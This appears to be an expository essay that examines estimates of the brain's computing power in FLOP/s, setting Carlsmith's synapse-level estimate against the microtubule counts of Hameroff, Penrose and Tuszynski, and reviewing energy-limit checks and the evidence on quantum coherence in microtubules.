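# Microtubule and quantum-computation objections to estimates of the brain's computing power

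## What synapse-level estimates count, and why Carlsmith's report leaves quantum views aside

Since at least the 1980s, researchers have tried to estimate how much computing the human brain does, usually in floating point operations per second (FLOP/s). A floating point operation is an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that a computer stores in a form like scientific notation. Forecasters use these estimates as one starting point for judging when AI might match human abilities. Counting the signals that pass between brain cells gives about 10^15 FLOP/s. Counting the protein parts of microtubules, which are tiny tubes inside those cells, gives about 10^27 operations per second, a trillion times more.

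Both counts start from roughly the same number of cells. They differ over which parts of a cell compute.

In the standard picture, the brain computes through signals between neurons. A typical neuron has a cell body, branching dendrites that receive signals, and an axon, a long fibre that carries signals away. Pumps in the cell's outer membrane maintain a voltage across it. When the voltage reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions flow in, and a brief electrical pulse called a spike travels down the axon. The axon's tips meet other cells at junctions called synapses. When a spike arrives at a synapse, calcium enters the axon's tip and triggers the release of chemicals, which cross a narrow gap and raise or lower the next neuron's voltage. Modellers often summarise the size of this effect as a single number, the synaptic weight. These weights change with past activity, which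 is one way the brain learns.

Microtubules are hollow tubes about 25 nanometres wide, built from a two-part protein called tubulin. They give a cell its shape and serve as tracks for its internal transport, and cells outside the brain have them too. Some theorists think microtubules also process information. The best-known theory of this kind, orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR), holds that quantum computations in microtubules give rise to consciousness (reviewed in Hameroff and Penrose 2014).

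### The question Carlsmith asked

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Joseph Carlsmith, 2020) examines the synapse-level estimate at length. Many earlier writers had offered a quick multiplication with little defence. Carlsmith, who trained in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts, many of them neuroscientists. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know when AI systems would be able to do what people do.

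Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough, given the right software, to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can perform. He defines a task as a specified relation between inputs and outputs. His examples include turning a description of a complex software problem into working code within an hour and completing a review of a *Nature* submission within a week. He compares the project to inspecting an old bridge to learn how many bricks a new one needs. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 is enough, but a better design might need far fewer. His figures are therefore estimates of how much computing power should be enough, not measurements of what the brain "really" computes, and he doubts that this phrase refers to a single quantity.

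Carlsmith leaves out any property that consists in something other than turning inputs into outputs, and he gives phenomenal consciousness (there being something it is like to have an experience) as an example. This removes much of the conflict with Orch OR, which could be right about where experience comes from without changing the number of FLOP/s that a task takes. Some conflict remains because Hameroff and Penrose also attribute moments of choice to the same process, and a choice would presumably affect behaviour.

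Carlsmith also considers only non-quantum computers, and he assumes that sufficiently powerful ones can do everything the brain does. Penrose has long disputed that assumption. Carlsmith lists him among the sceptics in an endnote but declines to argue the point, so the report provides no evidence on it.

Carlsmith reasons that a process inside a cell can affect task performance only by affecting the signals that cell sends to other cells. A model that reproduces the signalling can therefore omit or summarise everything else in the cell. The same applies to microtubules. If their activity affects when a neuron fires, a good model of the neuron's firing has to capture that effect, however much computation this takes. Microtubule activity that never changes any signal is irrelevant to the task, even if it is intricate.

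### From synapses to FLOP/s

The calculation starts with the number of synapses. Most estimates are between 1,000 and 10,000 per neuron, or 10^14 to 10^15 in a brain of about 100 billion neurons.

The next factor is how often a spike arrives at each synapse. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and several older estimates used an average of about 100. Carlsmith uses an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. Recordings from living animals mostly show rates between 0.01 and 10, and they may overstate the average because the usual methods tend to pick up the busiest cells. He gives most weight to evidence from the brain's energy use. Lennie's 2003 calculation from energy use put the average in the cortex at 0.16 spikes per second, and found that an average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. Multiplying the number of synapses by Carlsmith's range of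 firing rates gives 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses every second.

What remains is the cost of each spike. On the simplest view, a spike adds the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. That is one addition, so one FLOP. At the upper end he allows 100. This covers an estimate by the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, who budgeted 40 FLOPs for the way a spike's effect unfolds over about 20 milliseconds, and it leaves some room for whatever else the simple model misses. The full product is:

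10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second × 1 to 100 FLOPs per spike = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

A working model would also have to decide when each neuron fires, possibly at every time step, even when nothing happens. The least demanding neuron model Carlsmith considers needs about 100 FLOP/s per neuron, and a classic one that tracks the flow of ions through the membrane needs about a million. For 10^11 neurons, that again comes to between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s. He estimates that learning fits within the same upper limit. He also looked at other ways brain cells influence one another, such as signalling by non-neuronal cells and local electric fields, and guessed that none of them would raise the total by much. He acknowledges that his choices of "low" and "high" are not principled.

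The range could be too low. If a model had to update every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a spike arrived, it would need at least 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s. One group trained an artificial network to imitate a detailed simulation of a single cortical neuron. The network needed about 10^10 FLOP/s, which scales up to 10^21 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

The synapse-level estimate could also be too high. Open Philanthropy published a check that applies to every estimate made by counting parts. The V100, a graphics processor, has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 10^9 times a second. Someone who did not understand the chip might assume one operation per transistor per tick and estimate 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times the roughly 10^14 FLOP/s the chip actually delivers. Synapses could also be the wrong level at which to count the brain's operations, and the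 risk of overestimating grows as the parts counted get smaller.

Carlsmith used Landauer's limit to estimate an upper bound on the brain's computing power. The limit is the minimum heat released by erasing one bit, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. Converting this into a limit on FLOP/s requires two more assumptions. The smallest useful operation in the brain must erase at least one bit, or use at least as much energy as erasing one, and one FLOP must be enough to replace that operation. Carlsmith found both assumptions plausible, and several experts he consulted were confident in them, but he did not consider the argument conclusive.

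Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's task performance, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is required. He describes the underlying numbers as back-of-the-envelope estimates in a field without a consensus. A requirement of 10^27 would be a million times his upper figure, but he does not rule it out, since it falls within the small probability he leaves for requirements above 10^21.

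### The reasons for leaving quantum views out

The budget includes nothing for quantum computation. Carlsmith explains why in two endnotes, which contain some evidence about the brain but also some reasons that only explain why he limited his inquiry.

Carlsmith begins with expert opinion because, as he understands it, the large majority of experts believe the brain's information processing is purely classical, meaning that it doesn't use superpositions, quantum states that combine several alternatives at once. He quotes Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who wrote in their 2008 roadmap for emulating a brain in software, from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, that "practically all neuroscientists subscribe to the dogma" that neural activity is classical. They cited no survey, and the word "dogma" suggests an assumption rather than a finding. In the same sentence, they acknowledged dissenting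 proposals, mainly from physicists.

Agreement among neuroscientists is some evidence, since they are the people most likely to have encountered a phenomenon that classical models could not handle. But this report of their agreement is second-hand and 18 years old, and Carlsmith also interviewed Sandberg, so the two sources are not fully independent. The Future of Humanity Institute roadmap gives a better argument a few lines later. It reports no known evidence for quantum effects in the brain beyond ordinary quantum chemistry, and nothing the brain does that seems impossible to explain with classical computation. Its table of informal likelihoods rates it "very unlikely" that an emulation would need quantum computation.

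The next reason comes from the physicist Max Tegmark, who calculated that quantum states in the brain would lose coherence within 10^-13 to 10^-20 seconds, whereas neural processing takes 10^-3 to 10^-1 seconds. Carlsmith describes this kind of argument as the most influential one against quantum computation in the brain. The calculation is direct evidence, but it is only as good as its physical assumptions, which Carlsmith does not examine.

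Carlsmith qualifies his reasons for setting quantum views aside by noting that non-trivial quantum effects appear to play a role in photosynthesis, enzyme action and bird navigation. An argument based only on living things being too warm, wet and noisy would have ruled out those effects as well. He credits the philosopher of physics David Wallace with suggesting that he address this point. These examples weaken the general argument more than Tegmark's, which relies on specific timescales, and they give no positive reason to think that neurons compute with quantum states.

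In 2015 the physicist Matthew Fisher put forward a proposal that is meant to avoid the timescale problem altogether. Carlsmith, judging "at a glance", thought that the work had so far shown only that some form of quantum computation in the brain was theoretically possible. Fisher said much the same in a 2019 talk, calling his idea "a story at this stage" that needed experiments. The lack of experimental support is a reason to give the idea less credence, but a much weaker reason than a failed test would be, and Carlsmith was judging the research as it stood in 2020.

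The last reason is that the hypothesis plays a comparatively small role in mainstream neuroscience and would open "an additional can of worms". This is a sensible way to limit the scope of a report that already ran to hundreds of endnotes, but it does little to make the hypothesis less likely. Carlsmith observes elsewhere that neuroscientists' theories seldom include things they cannot see or manipulate. The instruments have improved since the 2008 roadmap. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) report that electrical recording has gone from a few hundred neurons at once to several thousand, but those probes pick up the electrical activity of cells and cannot measure the state of a microtubule.

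Carlsmith sets quantum computation aside but does not give it a probability of zero. He calls it "a further category of uncertainty" and groups it with the other mechanisms he did not investigate. His best guess is that capturing all of these mechanisms, known and unknown, would not take substantially more FLOP/s than the spikes, synapses and learning already in the budget. He bases this guess mainly on computational neuroscientists' view that spikes, synapses and learning are the brain's primary means of processing information, though he admits that this view could reflect outdated assumptions or the limits of experiments. The weakness is that he relies on the same professional opinion partly to justify leaving the quantum hypothesis out and again to set the size of the allowance for leaving it out, so the allowance gives no separate reassurance to anyone who distrusts that opinion.

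Microtubules might also compute without any quantum effects. *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?* traces the quantum proposals back to earlier models in which tubulins process information classically and help to regulate the cell's activity. Carlsmith omits classical microtubule dynamics for different reasons than he omits quantum views. He was short of time, and his impression was that they do not feature very prominently in discussions of the topic. His lack of time is no evidence about the brain, and his impression is very weak evidence. Tegmark's calculation does not count against classical models either, because a classical process has no superposition to lose.

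Carlsmith's survey of earlier estimates does include one classical microtubule count, apparently with an error. The main text gives the physicist Jack Tuszynski's figure as 10^21 FLOP/s, but the endnote quotes him as saying 10^28, which matches his published lecture, Tuszynski (2006). The correction moves the count from the edge of what Carlsmith considers at all likely, where a few other high estimates also fall, to ten million times beyond it. The report's case against a number that high rests on the energy argument and the example of the V100.

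## How the microtubule counts are made, and what they count

The best-known microtubule figure, 10^27 operations per second, comes from Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff, who developed Orch OR, but the calculation doesn't use the quantum part of their theory. An objection to either the theory or the figure can therefore leave the other unaffected.

### How Orch OR works

In the early 1990s Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist, had a model of microtubules as computers. The mathematician Roger Penrose had a proposal about how quantum states collapse, but no candidate for where in the brain this could happen. Orch OR combines the two. Hameroff and Penrose (2014), in *Consciousness in the universe*, start from the tubulin's dipole, a slight separation of charge that can point one of two ways along the microtubule. The two directions can represent the two values of a bit, and a dipole in a superposition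 of both is a quantum bit, or qubit. Hameroff and Penrose now lean towards a magnetic version of the dipole, based on electron spin.

Signals arriving at a neuron's synapses set up the pattern of tubulin states in its dendrites and cell body. This is the "orchestration" in the theory's name. Each tubulin interacts with its six nearest neighbours in the lattice, and the whole pattern changes according to the Schrödinger equation, which describes how a quantum state changes over time. The tubulins become entangled, meaning they share a single quantum state. Hameroff and Penrose suggest that entanglement could also reach neighbouring neurons through gap junctions, channels that connect the insides of two cells.

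Textbook quantum mechanics has a superposition end when someone measures it. Penrose thinks that gravity ends it even if nothing outside interferes. A tubulin in two states at once has its atomic nuclei in two very slightly different places, and in general relativity each arrangement of mass curves space and time differently. Penrose holds that the two curvatures can coexist only for a limited time, on average

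τ ≈ ħ/E_G

Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 10^-34 joule-seconds, and E_G is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two arrangements of mass. If one arrangement is a shifted copy of the other, E_G is the energy it would take to pull the copies apart against their mutual gravity. More mass means a larger E_G and an earlier collapse. An isolated electron might stay in superposition for thousands of years, while a cat's superposition would collapse in less than 10^-43 seconds.

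According to Orch OR, the collapse of an orchestrated superposition is a moment of conscious experience. It also leaves each tubulin in one definite state, and those states help determine whether the neuron fires and how its synapses change. The cycle repeats perhaps 40 times a second.

Hameroff and Penrose calculate that about 2 × 10^10 tubulins must be in superposition together for a collapse to occur after 25 milliseconds, which would match a 40-per-second rhythm in recordings of brain activity. If one tubulin in a thousand took part, these would come from 20,000 neurons. They have also proposed a variant in which collapses occur after only 10^-8 seconds, and conscious moments follow a much slower beat between two nearby frequencies. The superposition then has to last for far less time, but it must include tubulins from roughly a billion neurons. They describe all these numbers as extremely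 rough.

They also use the term "quantum computation" loosely, to mean any process in which information takes some discrete form and changes according to the Schrödinger equation. This definition doesn't require a particular set of logical operations or an algorithm.

### From tubulins to 10^27

The count itself appears in an earlier passage of the same paper, on microtubules as classical automata, grids of units that update according to the states of their neighbours. Hameroff and Penrose take 10^9 tubulins per neuron, treat each as a two-state switch, and assume that it switches ten million times a second:

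10^9 tubulins × 10^7 switches per second = 10^16 operations per second per neuron

A microtubule count of 10^16 per second for each neuron, multiplied by 10^11 neurons, gives 10^27 per second for the brain. A conventional estimate, with 1,000 synapses per neuron and 100 signals per second at each synapse, gives 10^16 per second for the entire brain, which equals the microtubule count for a single neuron.

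The switching rate is the least certain input. Hameroff and Penrose note that proteins change shape in anywhere from a millionth to a hundred-billionth of a second. The slowest rate in that range would make the total ten times smaller, and the fastest would make it ten thousand times larger. In their recent papers, they rely on dipoles rather than shape changes, and cite electrical resonances near ten megahertz in single microtubules. But a structure that conducts best at some frequency does not necessarily perform a logical step on every cycle.

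Hameroff has given lower totals in talks and interviews. In a podcast interview, Skeptiko's *Dr. Stuart Hameroff On Quantum Consciousness and Moving Singularity Goal Posts*, he used 10^8 tubulins per neuron, which gives 10^15 operations per second per neuron and 10^26 per brain. The New Atlantis (2009) reported a figure of 10^25 from his talk at that year's Singularity Summit. He used these figures to challenge forecasts of the singularity, the point at which machines overtake human intelligence. He told Skeptiko's host that AI researchers count neurons firing and arrive at about 10^15 for the brain, so microtubules push the goalpost "way, way downstream into the future". He added that this was "without even bringing in the quantum business". His argument against the forecasts therefore relies only on classical computation and would still apply if Orch OR were wrong.

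### Tuszynski's larger count

Jack Tuszynski's figure is higher still and explicitly classical. Tuszynski (2006) called Orch OR interesting but left it aside, and set out to show that neurons have amazing computing power "even within the classical realm". The short decoherence times that Tegmark calculated don't affect a classical count like this.

Tuszynski begins with the states available to one tubulin, a two-part protein he calls a dimer. Each half has a flexible tail that can stand up from the microtubule's surface or bend down and stick to it, which makes four combinations. He also counts at least four states for an electron that hops between two places inside the protein, and two for the breakdown of GTP, which supplies the microtubule with energy. Multiplying these gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 states. A mid-sized microtubule has 1,250 rings of 13 dimers each, or 16,250 dimers.

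From these inputs Tuszynski gets "about 100 kilobytes per microtubule", which looks ten times too high. Something with 32 possible states stores five bits, because 2^5 = 32, so the microtubule can store 81,250 bits, or about 10 kilobytes. He may have multiplied by 32 instead of five, which gives 520,000 bits, or 65 kilobytes, and rounded that up to 100. Or he may have rounded 81,250 bits to 100 kilobits and then written kilobytes by mistake.

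He allows a gigabyte per neuron, which implies about 10,000 microtubules in each, and assumes ten billion neurons, for a total of 10^19 bytes. The states change about once a nanosecond, so he multiplies by 10^9 and gets 10^28 "flops per brain". Correcting the storage figure would lower this to 10^27, but ten billion neurons is too few by a factor of nearly ten, and correcting that as well would bring the total back to roughly 10^28.

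The last multiplication is a more serious error than the mistake about bits. It counts every change in a byte of storage as a floating point operation, which would make a memory chip a processor.

The 10^21 that Carlsmith lists for Tuszynski is probably a copying error, since the entry just before it has the same figure. That entry is for the philosopher Paul Thagard, who in 2002 proposed counting all the brain's proteins as processors. In the passage Carlsmith quotes, Thagard multiplies a billion by 100 billion and gets 10^17 instead of 10^20. Thagard acknowledged that it might not be legitimate to treat each protein as a separate processor.

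### When a change of state is an operation

Thagard's doubt applies to the microtubule counts too. They give the number of changes that could take place, but a change is a step in a computation only if it depends on other states in a regular way and something later depends on it. Water molecules constantly knock a protein's tail about. A tail that flips up and down a billion times a second only because of this would add a billion to the count, even though it processes no information.

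Hameroff and Penrose handle this point better than Tuszynski, because their automata include rules for how neighbouring tubulins affect one another. If real microtubules followed such rules, switching would be a kind of computation. But the figure of 10^16 per neuron depends on every tubulin taking a useful step at every tick. In the quantum part of the same paper, they expect only a fraction of a neuron's tubulins to be involved in consciousness, and their worked example uses 0.1%.

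There is also no natural unit to count. Carlsmith defines an operation as a relation between inputs and outputs that someone has chosen to treat as basic for a particular analysis. The brain opens and closes ion channels far more often than it sends spikes through synapses, and anyone who counts only one of these should explain why. The New Atlantis's reporter made a similar complaint after Hameroff's talk, noting that one computer may need thousands of steps to do what another does in one.

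Estimates of the brain's computing power rise steeply as the parts being modelled get smaller. The Future of Humanity Institute's roadmap estimated that emulating a brain would take 10^15 FLOP/s with a model of neuron populations and 10^43 with a model of the random behaviour of single molecules. The brain performs the same tasks in both cases, but the molecular model has to reproduce much more of its physics. Carlsmith gives an example from engineering, in which programmers simulated an old microprocessor, the 6502, transistor by transistor. The simulation ran about a thousand times slower than the original chip, on a computer with a clock about a thousand times faster. Someone who judged the 6502 by the computation needed for that simulation would overestimate its computing power by a factor of about a million.

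Quantum operations are harder still to convert into FLOPs, because the number of FLOPs each one takes depends on the rest of the computation. A conventional computer must in general store 2^n numbers to simulate n entangled qubits exactly, and a single operation can change all of those numbers. For 50 qubits that is about 10^15 numbers, and no conceivable computer could store enough for 2 × 10^10 qubits. But many entangled states can be described with far fewer numbers. If 2 × 10^10 tubulins could only point all one way or all the other, two numbers would describe their state, and simulating it would take a few FLOPs.

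In Orch OR, Hameroff and Penrose propose that dipoles act collectively along chains of tubulins. This would make the number of independent qubits smaller than the number of tubulins, but they don't settle how much smaller. Matching the brain's output could also take less computation than simulating its quantum state, because a conventional program might reach the same answer by another method. And if Penrose is right in arguing from Gödel's theorem that human understanding is not computable, no number of FLOPs would be enough. So 10^27, which comes from a different calculation, is not a middle estimate, or even a lower bound, for the computation needed to imitate Orch OR.

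### The energy check

Landauer's limit provides a check on the counts that doesn't depend on how microtubules work. On the brain's 20 watts, the limit allows about 7 × 10^21 bit erasures per second. If each of 10^27 operations per second erased one bit, the brain would need about three million watts.

| Count | Operations per second, whole brain | Least power if each operation erases one bit |
|---|---|---|
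| Thagard, proteins | 10^21 | 3 watts |
| Hameroff, 2009 talk | 10^25 | 30 kilowatts |
| Hameroff, podcast | 10^26 | 300 kilowatts |
| Hameroff and Penrose | 10^27 | 3 megawatts |
| Tuszynski | 10^28 | 30 megawatts |

Even the lowest microtubule estimate would require more than a thousand times the brain's energy budget. Carlsmith puts the brain's maximum consumption of ATP, its main energy-carrying molecule, at roughly 2 × 10^20 molecules per second. At 10^27 operations per second, each molecule would have to power about five million operations.

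Tuszynski includes the breakdown of GTP among the states that change every nanosecond. GTP releases about as much energy as ATP, and his figures imply around 10^18 tubulins in the brain. If each broke down a GTP molecule every nanosecond, they would use about ten million times more energy than the brain has. Dropping GTP would only reduce his 32 states to 16, but its inclusion suggests that he multiplied together everything that could vary without checking how fast each part could change.

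Defenders of the microtubule counts can fairly reply to the table that Landauer's limit sets a minimum energy only for erasing information, and that a computation need not erase any. A step erases nothing, and is called reversible, if you can work out its input from its output. Multiplication, for example, becomes reversible if the machine keeps one of the two original numbers. In principle any computation can be done reversibly, and Carlsmith understands the extra time and memory to be fairly modest. Quantum evolution under the Schrödinger equation is reversible, so the superposed phase of Orch OR would erase nothing.

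That reply removes the minimum energy per step, but the brain would still have to perform 10^27 steps per second on 20 watts. Each step could lose no more than about 2 × 10^-26 joules, which is 150,000 times less than Landauer's minimum for erasing a bit. Errors would also have to be rare. Correcting an error erases information, because it discards the record of what went wrong, so the brain would have enough energy to correct at most about one step in 140,000. For comparison, the V100 graphics processor uses roughly a billion times Landauer's minimum for each FLOP. Michael Frank, a researcher in reversible computing, has said that useful hardware of this kind would make today's best devices look extremely crude.

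Once a collapse has left the tubulins in definite states, the next round of input must overwrite those states, which erases the information they held. In the 25-millisecond version of Orch OR, this happens 40 times a second and erases at most 2 × 10^10 bits each time. At Landauer's limit, that would take a few billionths of a watt, so the limit is no obstacle to this version. But this version would deliver fewer than 10^12 bits per second to the rest of the brain, however much computation took place between collapses.

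The faster variant does have a problem with power consumption. Scaling up the number of tubulins in proportion gives about 5 × 10^16 per collapse. If collapses happened ten million times a second and each tubulin had to be reset every time, the resets alone would take about 1,500 watts.

Reading out a result takes more energy than resetting it, because a signal must rise above the surrounding noise to affect whether a neuron fires. If reading out each bit took even one ATP molecule, the brain could read out at most 2 × 10^20 bits per second.

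Carlsmith cautions that Landauer's limit is not a clean upper bound on the FLOP/s needed, because it limits bit erasures, not FLOPs. He is most persuaded by arguments about the brain's known machinery, which is warm, noisy and wasteful. A single spike in the cortex uses more than ten billion times the energy needed to erase a bit. Frank, one of the experts he consulted, thought some brain processes might be nearly reversible.

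Carlsmith grants that the brain could contain a reversible computing process that nobody can yet detect. Ordinary protein switching in warm, crowded fluid is a poor candidate, since a reversible computer has to avoid friction and random collisions. A count near 10^27 would therefore need something like the protected quantum states that Hameroff and Tuszynski both left out of their calculations.

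## Whether microtubules can hold and use quantum states

Anyone who wants to raise an estimate of the brain's computing power on quantum grounds has to defend four claims: microtubules have quantum states beyond ordinary chemistry, the states last long enough to be useful, they carry out a computation, and the result changes what neurons do. Theorists have argued mainly about how long the states last, while laboratory work has mostly addressed whether they exist. No experiment so far connects all four claims.

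### How long a superposition could last

A superposition stops being usable once its surroundings hold a record of which alternative is the case. Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated how quickly this happens to electric charges near a dissolved ion. If a charge is in two places at once, it pulls on the ion slightly differently from each place, and the ion's motion becomes the record. The time this takes is roughly

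τ ≈ a³ √(mkT) / (N g q² s)

Here, a is the distance to the ion, m is the ion's mass, kT is the thermal energy at body temperature, N is the number of elementary charges in superposition, g is Coulomb's constant, q is the charge of an electron, and s is the distance between the two places. More charge or a wider separation shortens the time.

For microtubules, Tegmark considered a kink, a travelling boundary where the tubulins' dipoles reverse direction. He counted about 1,000 elementary charges around the kink, put the nearest ion 26 nanometres away, and assumed that a superposed kink's two positions were at least 24 nanometres apart, the width of a microtubule. He calculated that the superposition would last about 10^-13 seconds. A kink takes millions of times longer, about 5 × 10^-7 seconds, to cross even a short microtubule, so the superposition would disappear well before the kink had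 crossed.

He also considered a neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing. About a million sodium ions would be on both sides of the cell membrane at once, and collisions with water molecules or other ions would end the superposition in about 10^-20 seconds, far too soon for it to affect any neural process. Supporters of Orch OR accept this second result, because in their theory firing itself is never in superposition.

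In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszynski rejected the estimate based on a kink in superposition, because nobody had proposed such a state. In Orch OR as it then stood, a tubulin takes two shapes at once, and its atomic nuclei have to shift only by about their own width, a few femtometres (10^-15 metres). Hagan and his co-authors used that distance instead of 24 nanometres, replaced the 1,000 charges with tubulin's calculated dipole, and assumed that the surrounding medium weakens electric forces tenfold. With these changes, they calculated that the superposition would last 10^-5 to 10^-4 seconds.

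The shorter distance accounts for a factor of about ten million in that gain, and the other changes contribute a further factor of ten to a hundred. It is also the most doubtful change. Tubulins respond to their neighbours' electric fields, and if a tubulin's two states differ enough to affect its neighbours, they will also affect nearby ions. Reversing the whole dipole component in the revised calculation would be like moving an electron's charge about 14 nanometres. A qubit might need a much smaller shift of charge, but Hagan and colleagues don't calculate the shift it would need.

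Their calculation also uses the dipole of a single tubulin, whereas Orch OR requires about 2 × 10^10 tubulins in one shared state. Tegmark's treatment of sodium ions implies that a superposition in which N particles all differ decays N times faster than one in which a single particle differs. If the tubulins lose coherence independently of one another, a coherence time of 10^-4 seconds falls to 5 × 10^-15 seconds.

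Hagan and colleagues reasonably object that Tegmark's formula gives shorter coherence times at lower temperatures, when real quantum devices generally perform better in the cold. But their revised formula contains the same √T factor, so the objection weakens both results.

Even 10^-4 seconds is 250 times too short for the version of Orch OR in which a collapse takes 25 milliseconds. Hagan and colleagues suggest that a gel of the protein actin forms around bundles of microtubules during the quantum phase. They think layers of ordered water would then keep disruptive ions hundreds of nanometres away, extending coherence to between 10^-2 and 10^-1 seconds. Afterwards the gel would liquefy and let the result out. Actin in neurons does switch between gel and liquid, in step with the release of neurotransmitter, but the isolation is conjecture. Hagan and colleagues also conjecture that metabolic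 energy could sustain the quantum state, as a power supply sustains a laser.

Mavromatos, Mershin and Nanopoulos (2025), in *On the Potential of Microtubules for Scalable Quantum Computation*, also rely on ordered water, but inside the tube. In their model, a layer of water one or two nanometres thick couples so strongly to the tubulin wall that the microtubule behaves like a mirrored cavity trapping light. They assume that coherence is lost mainly through leaks in this cavity, and estimate that it lasts 10^-7 to 10^-6 seconds. A wave travelling at their maximum speed of 155 metres per second would cross a micrometre of microtubule in less than a tenth of even the shorter time. A rival calculation, which treats the cell's fluid as a cloud of moving charges, gives only 1 to 100 femtoseconds (10^-15 to 10^-13 seconds). They reject it because it leaves out the ordered water, so the disagreement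 is about the properties of that water.

Echternach (2026), an independent researcher who favours the quantum hypothesis, gives a more modest estimate in *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale*. The estimate starts from measurements of water in channels 1.5 nanometres high, where the water screens electric forces about 14 times better than ordinary water. Echternach squares that factor, which lengthens Tegmark's time to 2 × 10^-11 seconds. In Tegmark's formula, the time rises only in proportion to the screening, which would give about 10^-12 seconds. The channels had flat, inert walls, and Echternach acknowledges that water next to a rough, charged protein may behave differently.

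| Calculation | Coherence time in seconds | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | 10^-13 | A kink with 1,000 charges is in two places 24 nanometres apart |
| Echternach | 2 × 10^-11 | Water beside tubulin screens charge as well as water in a narrow channel |
| Mavromatos and colleagues | 10^-7 to 10^-6 | Ordered water turns the tube into a cavity |
| Hagan and colleagues | 10^-5 to 10^-4 | Nuclei shift by a few femtometres |
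| Hagan and colleagues, with gel | 10^-2 to 10^-1 | Actin gel keeps ions away from whole bundles |

Several of these calculated coherence times would be long enough for the faster variant of Orch OR, in which collapse occurs after 10^-8 seconds. But in that variant a single quantum state spans roughly a billion neurons, and none of the calculations covers a state that large.

Tegmark also argued, without relying on the numbers, that any long-lived quantum system in the brain would lose its coherence as soon as it communicated with neurons. This is a strong objection to the idea that consciousness is a quantum state in constant contact with neural firing. It is a weaker objection to quantum computation, because a quantum computer only has to stay isolated until someone reads the answer, when it loses its superposition anyway. The cycle of gel and liquid is meant to provide that isolation.

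### Whether tubulin can switch as the theory requires

Besides long coherence, the original Penrose-Hameroff theory needed tubulin to switch between two shapes coherently and quickly. In *The Penrose-Hameroff Orchestrated Objective-Reduction Proposal for Human Consciousness is Not Biologically Feasible*, Reimers, McKemmish and colleagues compared the theory with experiments on how microtubules assemble and move, and concluded that tubulin lacks the properties to do this.

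Reimers and colleagues also examined Fröhlich condensation, in which a steady supply of energy makes many molecules vibrate in unison. Orch OR's supporters had hoped this would produce coherent motion at body temperature. The researchers concluded that no biologically feasible revision of Orch OR would yield a quantum processor.

Hameroff and Penrose have since replaced changes of shape with dipoles. *The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction* (Sergi, Messina and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version, in which electrons oscillate in the ring-shaped parts of certain amino acids. Electrons are light and can move without the protein refolding, so this version meets the objection about shape, but not the wider objection about condensation.

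The change also leaves the theory with less support from calculation. Sergi and colleagues, who are sympathetic to Orch OR, know of only one computational study of its decoherence and collapse times, the reply to Tegmark, and that study assumed changes of shape. They say that entanglement between neurons has yet to be proven, and they found no theoretical work on how synaptic activity would direct the quantum states. Without such an account, the theory doesn't define a computation whose operations could be counted.

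### Fisher's nuclear spins

Fisher's 2015 proposal uses the spins of phosphorus nuclei, which interact far more weakly with their surroundings than electric charges do. Six of these nuclei would sit inside a Posner molecule, a small cluster of calcium and phosphate, and their spins might stay coherent for seconds or minutes. If two neurons each took up one of a pair of entangled clusters, the clusters could release their calcium together and trigger both neurons to release neurotransmitter at the same time.

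Ma and Wang (2026) review later work on the proposal in *Quantum theories of consciousness*. In 2018 Player and Hore accounted for the magnetic forces between nuclei in the same cluster and found that entanglement would probably not last for seconds. In 2020 Chen and colleagues deepened anaesthesia in mice by removing calcium from the fluid in their brains, then reversed the effect with either calcium-43, which has nuclear spin, or calcium-40, which does not. The two worked equally well, contrary to one of the predictions associated with the proposal.

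Other isotope experiments did find differences. Xenon isotopes with nuclear spin are weaker anaesthetics in mice than those without it, and two lithium isotopes affect animals' behaviour differently. Ma and Wang point out that short-lived pairs of electrons, or ordinary pharmacology, might explain these results without Posner molecules. Nobody has directly observed entangled spins in a Posner molecule. The proposal does not support counts based on tubulin, because its qubits are in Posner molecules.

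### Quantum effects elsewhere in biology

The evidence on photosynthesis, one of Carlsmith's examples, is disputed. In 2007 researchers reported long-lived coherence in a bacterial light-harvesting protein at 77 kelvin, and in 2010 others reported it in marine algae at room temperature. According to Echternach, researchers have since attributed much of the signal to molecular vibrations, and still disagree about whether electronic coherence helps the organism. A 2025 simulation found persistent quantum effects that simpler models had missed. Birds' magnetic sense and tunnelling in enzymes are better examples of useful quantum effects, but neither involves a large entangled state that computes.

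The coherence in algal photosynthesis lasted about 400 femtoseconds, or 4 × 10^-13 seconds, which is close to Tegmark's figure for microtubules, although the result is often cited against him. That may be long enough to move energy between neighbouring molecules, but even the faster variant of Orch OR needs coherence to last at least 25,000 times longer.

### Experiments with light

Tubulin contains tryptophan, an amino acid that absorbs ultraviolet light and glows. Babcock and colleagues (2024) measured the fraction of absorbed photons that were re-emitted at room temperature. Echternach gives this fraction as 12.4% for free tryptophan, 6.8% for separate tubulins and 17.6% for assembled microtubules. Babcock and colleagues interpret the increase as superradiance, in which many molecules share an excitation and emit light cooperatively. They also calculated that larger structures, such as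 bundles of microtubules in axons, could emit thousands of times faster than a single tryptophan, but they did not measure this.

This is some of the best evidence that a collective quantum effect exists in microtubules, but two reviews published in 2026 leave open whether classical accounts of light emission could explain such signals. The experiment provides little evidence about how long coherence lasts and none about computation. The experimenters also supplied the ultraviolet light. One photon at the wavelength used carries about seven times the energy a cell gets from a molecule of ATP, so a brain that relied on these excitations would need some way to produce them.

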